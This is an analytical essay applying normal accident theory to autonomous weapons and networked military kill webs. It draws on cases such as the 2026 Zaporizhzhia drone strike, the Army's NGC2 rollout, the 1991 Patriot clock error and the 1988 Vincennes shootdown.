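- the inherent hazard, which includes the warhead, the type of target and the surroundings;
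- the time before anyone can correct the failure;
- the speed at which the weapon attacks;
- the amount of ammunition it carries;
- the area it can reach.

An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

An autonomous weapon can make no more wrong attacks than it has munitions aboard, and no more than its rate of attack multiplied by the time before someone intervenes. Suppose a drone carries six missiles and fires one every 20 minutes. It can make three wrong attacks if its controllers need an hour to notice a fault and stop it, and six if they have no way to reach it.

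The right to intervene is of little use if events move too fast. Scharre draws an analogy to a passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car. An attentive passenger might prevent harm in slow traffic, but one who has stopped paying attention at highway speed has only the illusion of control.

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons and supposes that they all have the same seeker and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of the weapons are real, the HARM missile and the Harpy. The other two are hypothetical drones that could return to base, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous.

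A HARM flies for only a few minutes, so it would hit the wrong object only if that object were in the seeker's view during that time. After a mistaken hit, the crew could stop firing. A Harpy searches a much larger area for hours, so it is more likely to come across something it misidentifies. Each Harpy can still destroy only one object, but its operators may be unable to recall others already in the air.

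The semi-autonomous drone would search as widely as a Harpy, then radio the target's details to a controller, perhaps with an image, and wait for approval. One missile might go astray before the controller noticed the pattern and halted the attacks. The fully autonomous drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. It might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles. Scharre notes that a whole fleet with the same fault could do even more damage.

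The technical failure is identical in all four cases, so the difference in harm comes from what a person can still decide. A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands in a city, while people launching a Harpy can judge only the general area. Launching a Harpy is still a decision to use force. A recoverable drone could go on patrol before any fighting had begun, and if it were fully autonomous, its actions might in effect determine whether fighting started.

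A malfunctioning weapon can also cause trouble without attacking anything, a point Scharre credits to John Borrie of UNIDIR. If an armed drone stopped responding to commands, commanders would have to plan around it as they would around a minefield, but over a much wider area.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Autonomous weapons now exist, although Scharre wrote in 2016 that they "generally do not exist." Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian strike drone that selects its own targets. Ukraine had already used such weapons in a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, where ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

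On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* reported on August 24 that the drone had used AI to choose its final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, who called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians.

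Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence in the newspaper's report. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged model, flying in a group of about six. The drones transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of Molniya drones that had struck the city. The data on the computer module was not encrypted, so they could see stored terrain images and code showing which objects the software could recognize. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where the software would search for something like a propane tank and steer the drone into it.

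This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, one side in the war, and the newspaper's photographs show the wreckage of other drones. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering, but it is less certain what the software selected in its last seconds.

The drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there before reaching a tank, according to The Insider. This is a component failure in Perrow's sense, because the effects of an explosive drone failing to avoid a wall are obvious. Nothing in the published account suggests that several small failures combined in a surprising way, and the other drones could not have misled this one by radio, since none was transmitting. Weapons that are linear on Perrow's chart can still kill bystanders.

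Calling these deaths an accident may be too generous. Russian forces sent an armed drone to a gas station in a city, and the three people it killed might also have died if it had hit the tank it was meant to hit. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it, the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. Better obstacle avoidance would have made the drone more reliable but no safer for people near the pumps.

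### Whether machine-speed forces fit the theory

The case for applying Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons is that they combine complexity with tight coupling. Weapons that can operate in varied surroundings need complicated software, and designers cannot check every way its parts might interact with one another and with the battlefield. Removing the person who approves each attack tightens the coupling by eliminating a pause in which someone might have noticed that something was wrong. Scharre concludes that accidents with such systems may be unlikely in any given period but become inevitable over a long enough one.

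UNIDIR reached a similar conclusion after an April 2016 meeting of experts that included Borrie and Scharre. In its paper, UNIDIR considers autonomous weapons likely to be highly complex and very tightly coupled. It adds that a weapon without these properties can still be part of a larger system that has them. For example, a simple missile may receive commands from a complex network.

UNIDIR's historical evidence is weaker. UNIDIR cites Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster as evidence that catastrophes occur despite careful design and training. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or the loss of Challenger as system accidents. If specialists who accept his theory disagree with him about which disasters it explains, the theory's categories are not very clear.

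Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, makes a general version of this complaint in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, defines its concepts so poorly that its scope is ambiguous, and is wrong in some crucial respects. His study of the 1998 accident at the Longford gas plant in Australia found more ordinary causes. According to *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a blog post on that study, plants like Longford are supposed to carry out a formal exercise in which staff imagine everything that might go wrong and devise a remedy for each problem. Longford had done this for only some of its risks.

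Perrow could accept most of this, and he explained why preventable accidents keep happening. Managers push for output, investigators find it convenient to blame operators, and the public suffers much of the harm. Pressure for output causes more small failures, which then have more chances to combine. War puts this pressure on everyone who builds or uses weapons, and in an extreme form, so it should increase both types of accident.

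Perrow placed systems on the chart by eye, which is a harder problem. Leveson and colleagues observe that he gave whole industries a single position, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft engineers favor conservative, loosely coupled designs. The accident records do not match the chart well either. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but have a very low accident rate, while mining is fairly low on the chart and has a long history of deaths. Leveson and colleagues are less fair when they count oil refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, because Perrow listed chemical plants separately, among the complex systems.

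Perrow himself admitted this danger in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He wrote that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, and that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" except by testing the scheme on other systems with more rigorous concepts.

An autonomous weapon's rating can depend on which criterion is given the most weight. A swarm counts as tightly coupled if timing matters most and as fairly loosely coupled if spare drones matter most, and Perrow's lists include no rule for choosing between the two. Leveson and colleagues recommend rating the actual design instead of the category. Engineers already distinguish coupling in time from coupling through data or control, and a military could specify limits on each.

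"Inevitable" also means little without a time period, as Shrivastava and colleagues objected. Suppose a type of weapon has one chance in 10,000 of a serious system accident in each year of service. Over 30 years, a single unit would have about a 0.3 percent chance of one. A thousand units would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one over the same period, if their accidents are independent. A risk per weapon that is negligible for a few air defense batteries can therefore make an accident almost certain in a large force. Scharre accepts that designers often cannot predict the rate accurately.

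### Testing the theory on oil refineries

Frederick Wolf (2001) tried to replace judgment by eye with measurement in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*. He noted that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984. Refineries suited such a test because many do similar work with different layouts.

*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how Wolf measured the complexity of refineries. Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes linking them, and the points where pipes meet or where staff control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of the largest number of states the plant could be in. This number grows very quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 combinations, and 20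 valves have more than a million. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions, as Perrow's theory predicts.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases (p = .01). *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a related study of 70 refineries over the same years, reports the same level of significance after controlling for complexity and coupling. Wolf inferred that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself.

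Wolf published an early version of this work with Eli Berniker in 1999. Perrow wrote that it measured complexity and coupling effectively and that it supported and even extended the theory.

The refinery results support the theory, but less strongly than Perrow suggested. The index is built from units, pipes and junctions, so it tends to be higher for refineries with more equipment, which also have more places for a leak to start. Some of the extra releases could therefore be simple component failures. The release count does not separate these from releases caused by unexpected interactions, which are the theory's subject. Sammarco also points out that the index applies only to refineries.

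Sammarco, who worked on mining safety for the US government, tried something similar for computer systems. He had 32 people operate and rate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. Five of his 15 measures of complexity correlated with how predictable, observable or usable people found the system, and all three ratings fell as complexity rose. This supports the claim that complexity makes a machine harder to understand, but because the experiment measured perceptions, it doesn't show how often the machine would have an accident.

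A comparable test of weapons would need designs that differ in complexity and coupling, with hours of use and accident counts for each. It would also have to separate system accidents from failures like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

Perrow observed that almost all technologies that began in the upper right corner had become more linear or more loosely coupled. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) proposed dividing a dangerous system into units joined by links that people monitor. Scharre's semi-autonomous drone follows this principle, because it must send its target to a controller and wait for an answer. It therefore cannot attack when an enemy jams its radio, which is one of the main reasons militaries want weapons that can attack without a controller's approval.

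## How linking sensors and weapons removes slack

A drone that waits for a controller's approval has slack, because the attack stops while someone looks at the target. Armed forces are building networks that shorten such waits. The steps from detecting a target to striking it make up a kill chain, in which people usually pass target data from one unit to the next. In a kill web, any sensor can send target data to any weapon, so video from one drone might direct a howitzer, a ship's missile or another drone. A kill web can tighten coupling even if none of its weapons is autonomous, because it removes slack from the steps before anyone fires.

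### From detection to strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck that seems to carry a rocket launcher. In a kill chain with human handovers, the drone's operator radios the position and a description to an intelligence analyst. The analyst compares them with older images and asks for another pass over the truck. An officer calls neighboring units to ask whether the truck is theirs and whether any aircraft are in the line of fire. A request to fire then goes to an artillery battery, where one team calculates the aim and reads it back before the gun crew fires.

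If all this takes 20 minutes, most of that time is spent waiting, and the truck may fire its rockets and leave. But several people have had to consider the report, and any of them could have stopped the strike by asking a question.

In a kill web, the same strike might take one minute. The drone's software creates a track, which is a running record of an object's position, movement and identity, and everyone on the network can use it at once. The table compares the two versions.

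| Step | Kill chain | Kill web | Slack lost | New path for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator describes the truck | Software labels it and posts a track | The operator's expressed doubts | A wrong label looks as certain as a right one |
| Identify | Analyst asks for another pass | Software merges the track with other reports | The second look | Copies of one report look like confirmation |
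| Decide | Officer calls other units and waits | Officer approves a recommendation on a screen | Time to query | Approval rests on an outdated or false picture |
| Assign | Request goes to one battery | Software offers the target to any weapon in range | The limit of one request to one battery | A false track reaches every shooter |
| Strike | Battery checks the aim and reads it back | Coordinates go straight to the weapon | The read-back | A wrong coordinate reaches the weapon unchecked |

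Real networks keep some of these pauses, and a person usually still approves the strike. That approval may not protect much if the person sees only the software's conclusions. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

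The Pentagon deliberately removed part of the second look at sensor data. In the early 2000s its planners promoted network-centric warfare, the idea that forces sharing data over a network would fight faster and better. *Network Complexity* (Alterman, 2004) describes a plan to post sensor data on the network before analysts had processed it, so that units in a hurry would get it sooner. Alterman suggested certifying sensors before they could publish to the network, as the military already did for aircraft sending messages over its tactical data link.

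False confirmation, in which a repeated report is mistaken for independent evidence, is easy to underestimate. Suppose a sensor mistakes an ordinary truck for a launcher 5 percent of the time. If two sensors err independently, both will be wrong about the same truck only 0.25 percent of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, relayed through another unit, the risk is still 5 percent, although the screen shows two reports. This problem occurred in November 1979, when American command posts all saw the same false attack.

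A false track also extends what Scharre calls damage potential from one weapon to a whole force. It can lead every unit in range to fire, whereas a faulty drone can misuse only the munitions it carries. More people can see the mistake, perhaps including someone who knows that the truck is friendly, but that person can help only if there is time to object. A broken network can also be dangerous. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter while the ship's data links were degraded.

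More data can slow people down. In *Organizing Network Centric Warfare*, a study for the Pentagon, Stulberg and Salomone (2006) describe a command center that receives 1.1 reports a minute and processes one a minute. By the twelfth minute, the staff are working on outdated information. After ten hours at these rates, 60 reports would be waiting, and commanders would be making decisions using information that was an hour old.

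Staff can discard some reports or let software sort them. Alterman expected the demand for speed to favor software, with more direct links between machines and more automated decision aids, increasingly removing people from the decision.

### The programs in late 2026

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's overall plan for connecting the sensors and weapons of every service. Aviation Week's *Unlocking the Force* describes the aim as decades old. Officials added another C, for "combined," to show that the United States fights alongside allies (Demarest 2023, *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*). In February 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable" version (Demarest 2024, *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). JADC2 has no single completion date because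 it is a goal shared by many programs.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began promoting mosaic warfare in 2017. It wanted forces made of many simple, cheap components that commanders could combine differently for each mission. The name comes from comparing such a force to a mosaic, where one tile can replace another, rather than a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece fits in only one place and losing it leaves a hole. DARPA also developed tools for this, including software to help commanders choose among sensors and weapons from different services. Because mosaic warfare is a way of designing a force, other programs can use parts of it without using the name.

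The US Army is already distributing its own network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces separate systems for jobs such as artillery, supply and airspace management with shared data. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, lists four layers: transport (which carries the data), infrastructure (including servers), data, and applications. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that a single interface, built around the defense company Anduril's Lattice software, holds more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The applications cover tasks from radio communication to planning and drone operations.

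### The "very high risk" memo

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology office's authorizing official for the NGC2 prototype, wrote a memo calling for the Army to treat the system as "very high risk." *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes the memo. The main fear was that an enemy could enter the system and stay there unnoticed, but several findings are also relevant to accidents.

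Any authorized user could reach every application and all data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. Applications from outside companies were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that the Army still had to assess.

The lack of a log and the use of programs that the Army had not examined are signs of interactive complexity as well as poor security. Without a log, investigators would struggle to learn how a false track had entered the system or who had altered it. Nobody could predict how the unexamined programs would affect one another.

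Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, which supplies data software for NGC2, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing security problems. This defense is reasonable, since the memo was about a prototype and such reviews are meant to find faults before wider use.

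Anduril had meanwhile advertised the prototype's speed. It reported that soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, had fired 26 live howitzer missions, and that crews using its system fired in seconds while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. Anduril sells the system, and its comparison treats delay only as a drawback. The crews with older equipment may have spent part of that time on checks as well as useless waiting.

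By July 2026 the Army had introduced more controls. Officials told Axios that every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use, and that security teams kept scanning it afterward. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and quarantined it automatically. Automatic quarantine loosens coupling because it can isolate one program before it affects the others. It could also take a tool away from soldiers during a battle, so they need another way to do the same job.

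### The 2026 trials and the decision to expand

The 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 with an industry team led by Anduril, and the 25th tested it with one led by Lockheed Martin. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes their largest exercises that spring. In May the 4th Division used the network across two training areas in Colorado while facing cyber and electromagnetic attacks. The 25th linked sensors, artillery and airspace management in Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States.

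In June the Army chose a common data layer for both divisions, with software from Anduril, Palantir and Raft. A common layer makes it much easier to share data and add new units, but a fault in it can reach both divisions, which had been using separately developed systems.

The last major test of NGC2 took place in July at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. According to Lawrence, some of the hardware worked poorly in the heat. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Division, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

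On July 29 the Army announced that it was ready to expand the system. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than moving too fast, and that the side that found and struck targets fastest would win. The argument has merit, because soldiers can die while their own side waits to strike an enemy launcher. But it gives the Army a reason to use any time the network saves to attack faster, rather than using some of it for checking.

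III Armored Corps began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September. I Corps, which oversees troops across the Indo-Pacific, began receiving software for the full system in October. The Army also awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million for one year to build more applications, as Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*.

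The speed of the expansion is uncertain. The Army has given Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion, but the commander of I Corps said in October that equipping his whole formation by the end of fiscal 2027 would depend on available resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Ceder reports that the Army's NGC2 budget request for that year was $904 million, while Axios reports $4 billion.

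### Why faster units depend more on one another

Dutch researchers Bart van Bezooijen and Eric-Hans Kramer applied normal accident theory to military networks in 2014. Kramer (2016) summarizes and develops their argument in *Have ICT innovations turned the principle of "organizational choice" into the principle of "infinite freedom"?*. The two researchers were responding to advocates of network-centric warfare, who expected units with good shared information to coordinate themselves without detailed orders. Some advocates called such a force loosely coupled because each unit would be free to act within the commander's general intent.

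Van Bezooijen and Kramer disagreed for two reasons. Information technology helps units react sooner by removing slack in time, and in their words, "Being quicker is a form of tighter coupling." Armies also organize around specialized units, such as an artillery battery or a helicopter squadron, which need one another for almost any task, and connecting them by data link does not make them less dependent. Because war is unpredictable, these units also interact in ways planners cannot fully anticipate, so the force has both of the properties Perrow considered dangerous, tight coupling and complex interactions.

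This again raises Perrow's conflict between central and local control. Van Bezooijen and Kramer concluded that networked forces need decentralized command, and that it works only if the connections between groups of units are weak.

Kramer illustrates the scale of the problem with a Dutch task force of 49 units. If every unit is linked to every other, there are 1,176 links (49 × 48 ÷ 2), whereas four units would need only six. Grouping the units reduces the number of links without shrinking the force. If the 49 units form seven groups of seven, and each group can do most of its work alone, there are 21 links within each group and 21 among the groups, for a total of 168.

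Kramer's main case is the same task force, which served in the Afghan province of Uruzgan from 2006 to 2010. It included a drone unit that had trained in the Netherlands in airspace closed to other traffic. In Uruzgan the unit had to share airspace with other aircraft, and it learned the rules partly by trial and error. One drone almost flew into an Apache helicopter after launch.

The other units did not understand the drone either. The control tower ordered launches at exact times, although the engine had to warm up first. Controllers expected the drone to see and avoid other aircraft, but it had no pilot on board and its camera pointed at the ground. Intelligence staff asked for a search for a red car, but the drone's camera was black and white.

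Kramer uses these episodes to distinguish a lack of information from a lack of understanding. A perfect data link could have shown the tower where the drone was at any moment, but it would not have led anyone to ask how long the engine took to warm up before the warm-up time caused trouble.

Kramer considers the objections that the drone unit was unusually unprepared and that the task force was not a modern network. He replies that his colleague found similar problems in other units and missions, which answers the first objection better than the second. A shared picture of the airspace, like the one the 25th Division tested, might well have warned the drone's crew about the Apache. The case shows that data links cannot replace knowledge of other units, but it is weak evidence that good links would have made the task force less safe.

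In *Caught in the Net*, Mukunda and Troy (2009) worry that military units that trust the network to bring help may specialize and keep fewer reserves of their own. This makes them more efficient as long as help arrives. Mukunda and Troy compare such units to banks before the 2008 financial crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, one fund lost $785 million. Frightened investors abandoned similar funds, and within a week banks had lost access to about $1 trillion in credit, more than 1,000 times the fund's loss.

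The figures are of little use for estimating the likely size of a military failure, because soldiers do not withdraw from a network as investors withdraw from a fund. The point about reserves is stronger, because a battery that has given up its own observers depends on the network's picture and can no longer check it independently.

### When a network loosens coupling

The idea of mosaic warfare is a serious objection to these arguments. If many sensors can serve many weapons, no single part is essential, so a force that loses some parts becomes weaker but keeps working. Engineers call this graceful degradation. Perrow's criteria support this view, since he treated substitutes and alternative methods as signs of loose coupling.

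In *Difficulties with Network Centric Warfare* (2004), Perrow was skeptical of the Pentagon's plans and expected "the fog of war being replaced by the fog of systems." He also warned that senior officers who could see everything would interfere in everything. But he considered four kinds of network adaptable and resilient: clusters of small firms, the American power grids, the internet and terrorist groups. In all of them, the lowest units largely ran themselves, and the network had grown gradually through trial and error rather than from a complete plan imposed from above.

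Power grids have alternative paths, but these loosen coupling only if they have spare capacity. When a power line fails, its current moves at once to other lines, which may fail too if they are already close to their limits. In August 2003, a cascade of failures left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. Similarly, a second weapons battery can't take over from the first if the network has already assigned the second a full list of targets.

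A kill web also handles lost equipment much better than false information. If an enemy destroys a drone, another can take over its search. But if a working drone labels a friendly truck as a launcher, every additional link spreads the error further. The network can therefore be tightly coupled when it receives a false track, even if it is loosely coupled when it loses equipment. Claims of graceful degradation usually concern lost equipment, although unintended engagements often begin with mistaken identity.

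A second sensor can stop the mistake if it observes the truck independently and the rules require its confirmation before anyone fires. Without that rule, the extra sensor may only supply more targets.

How much slack remains also depends on how commanders use the time that the network saves. In the earlier example, the kill chain took 20 minutes and the web took one. If the truck will stay for ten minutes, the chain misses it, while the web leaves nine minutes for another pass and a call to neighboring units. The faster network then gives people more time to think, but that benefit disappears if commanders fire after one minute and move on to the next target. The Army lists the ability to attack more targets in less time as an advantage of NGC2, which suggests that some of the saved minutes will go to additional attacks.

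Units must also be able to work without the network. NGC2 is more resilient than a single radio link because it can use satellites, private 5G and ground connections. But III Armored Corps is handing in its older network equipment as the new equipment arrives, which removes one possible substitute. The soldiers who kept whiteboard maps at Fort Irwin had a crude backup that software faults could not affect, although someone had to keep it up to date.

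Stulberg and Salomone conclude that no single way of organizing a networked force is best for every task, and that each design has its own drawbacks. A commander could reasonably let a missile defense share tracks and fire within seconds, while requiring an independent check before an attack on a truck that is not about to move. Holding both to the same speed would needlessly remove slack from the attack on the truck.

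Perrow recommended war games in which communications fail, commanders are missing and enemy hackers supply false information. Exercises with jamming and lost connections test whether a force can fight with less data. A separate test could plant one false track in the network and measure how many weapons receive it before someone notices, and how long that person takes to stop the attack.

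## Software faults in fielded weapon systems

Air defenses acted on false and muddled tracks long before the Army began building NGC2, and people died as a result. Most of these accidents involved a latent fault in fielded software, and some of that software ran exactly as its programmers had written it. Whether Perrow's theory explains the accidents depends largely on how much engineers and crews already knew about the danger.

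### The Patriot's clock

On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriots, the US Army's air defense missiles, was protecting the air base there but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a small error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

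A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where a Scud would appear next, and the radar then ignores everything outside that area, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

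The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert the count to seconds before it could make a prediction. It did this by multiplying by 0.1, which binary cannot express exactly because the digits repeat forever (0.000110011001100...), as those of one-third do in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits and dropped the rest, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second it counted.

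After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the error had reached about 0.34 seconds (3,600,000 × 0.000000095). GAO listed how far the range gate would move after different running times.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
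| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile traveling at about 2,000 meters a second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a slower speed for a Scud, 3,750 miles an hour, at which the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Patriot officials said that the radar would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 percent after eight hours, so the gate would reach that limit after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

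The fault would have mattered much less in the war the designers had planned for. They expected Patriots to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving often and operating for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in place for long periods and faced missiles more than twice as fast. Rebooting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but the crew at Dhahran had no reason to think a reboot was urgent.

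The Army knew about the problem before the attack. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them and shared the data, which reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama on February 11. The office released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not specify how long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

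Officials had the information they needed to calculate the 20-hour limit by simple proportion. If the message had told crews to restart every few hours, the radar would have searched the right place, although the battery might still have missed. This was closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident, because a single flaw had an effect that people could predict once they knew how crews were using the weapon.

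### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, three years before the computer error at Dhahran, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that can track hundreds of aircraft and ships at once and match targets with weapons. The computer's information was correct, but the crew reported the opposite.

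The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American commanders had warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend.

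An early mistake involved an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. An operator received it in a military mode, with a code the ship associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was sending only an ordinary code assigned by air traffic control. The operator's equipment picked up replies from a chosen area, which did not follow the aircraft unless someone moved it by hand. The area may have stayed over Bandar Abbas, and the reply may have come from a military aircraft there, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

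The airliner did not answer the ships' radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, had permission to fire when the airliner was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, one operator began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, although it was climbing. Rogers turned the firing key about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

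The ship's large screens could not display altitude in real time. Smaller console displays gave the altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different moments. They did this during a gun battle, while the ship heeled over in a 30-knot turn.

Fogarty's report attributed the false reports of descent partly to stress and "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Nancy Roberts sets out the objections in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992). (She taught at the Naval Postgraduate School and is not the Roberts who helped found the high-reliability school.) According to a memoir by Rogers, the medical team that visited the ship thought it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all have misread their displays in the same way. Rogers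 had an obvious interest in defending the crew, but the objection is reasonable.

Kristen Ann Dotterway, an Air Force captain, developed another explanation in a 1992 thesis with help from Rogers, based on track numbers, the labels a combat system gives to the objects it follows. Vincennes labeled the airliner 4474. The frigate Sides, which was sharing data with Vincennes, labeled the same aircraft 4131. Aegis matched both labels to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another American ship then gave 4474 to a Navy attack plane more than 100 miles away, and a British ship passed that track into the network Vincennes was using.

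When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone apparently typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console would then have displayed the Navy plane, which was descending. The ship's recordings give this account some support. For five seconds, an aircraft numbered 4474 was selected on one console. That aircraft was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was about 20 miles away and flying at roughly 360.

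The swapped number would explain how competent operators could report a descent that the airliner never made, but the timing fits poorly. The recorded selection came roughly a minute or more before the first report of a descent in Fogarty's timeline, and the operator who made that report repeated it until the ship fired its missiles. A simpler possibility is that someone mistook the decreasing distance to the aircraft for decreasing altitude.

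If Dotterway is right, this part of the accident seems to closely match what Perrow described. Two ships gave the same aircraft different track numbers, an automatic feature kept only one, a third ship reused the other, and a crew member under pressure typed in the old number. But Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that developers should have expected trouble from software that renumbers tracks without telling the operators. Nancy Roberts told him in an interview that risks of this kind were well established.

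Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had foreseen the problem of the missing altitude trend. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Jaffe told Ding that in the mid-1970s he had pressed for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and had ended up screaming at his boss. RCA's managers had some reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the imprecision of the radar beam. They also said that the Navy had never asked for it. After the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking into a display of "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

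It is uncertain whether the display would have saved the airliner. The chairman thought the false altitude reports were unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching, was not answering and was low enough to attack. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." He also criticized the officer who passed it to Rogers, because that officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console in front of him. The officer explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

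### Three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq relied too much on the system's output. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it is called automation bias. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned in training to trust the software.

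On March 23 (Ding's date; other accounts give March 22 or 24), a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder had failed, according to the Central Command findings in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The system still needed human approval to fire, and the battery's crew gave it, with about a minute to decide how to respond to what appeared to be an attack on their own radar.

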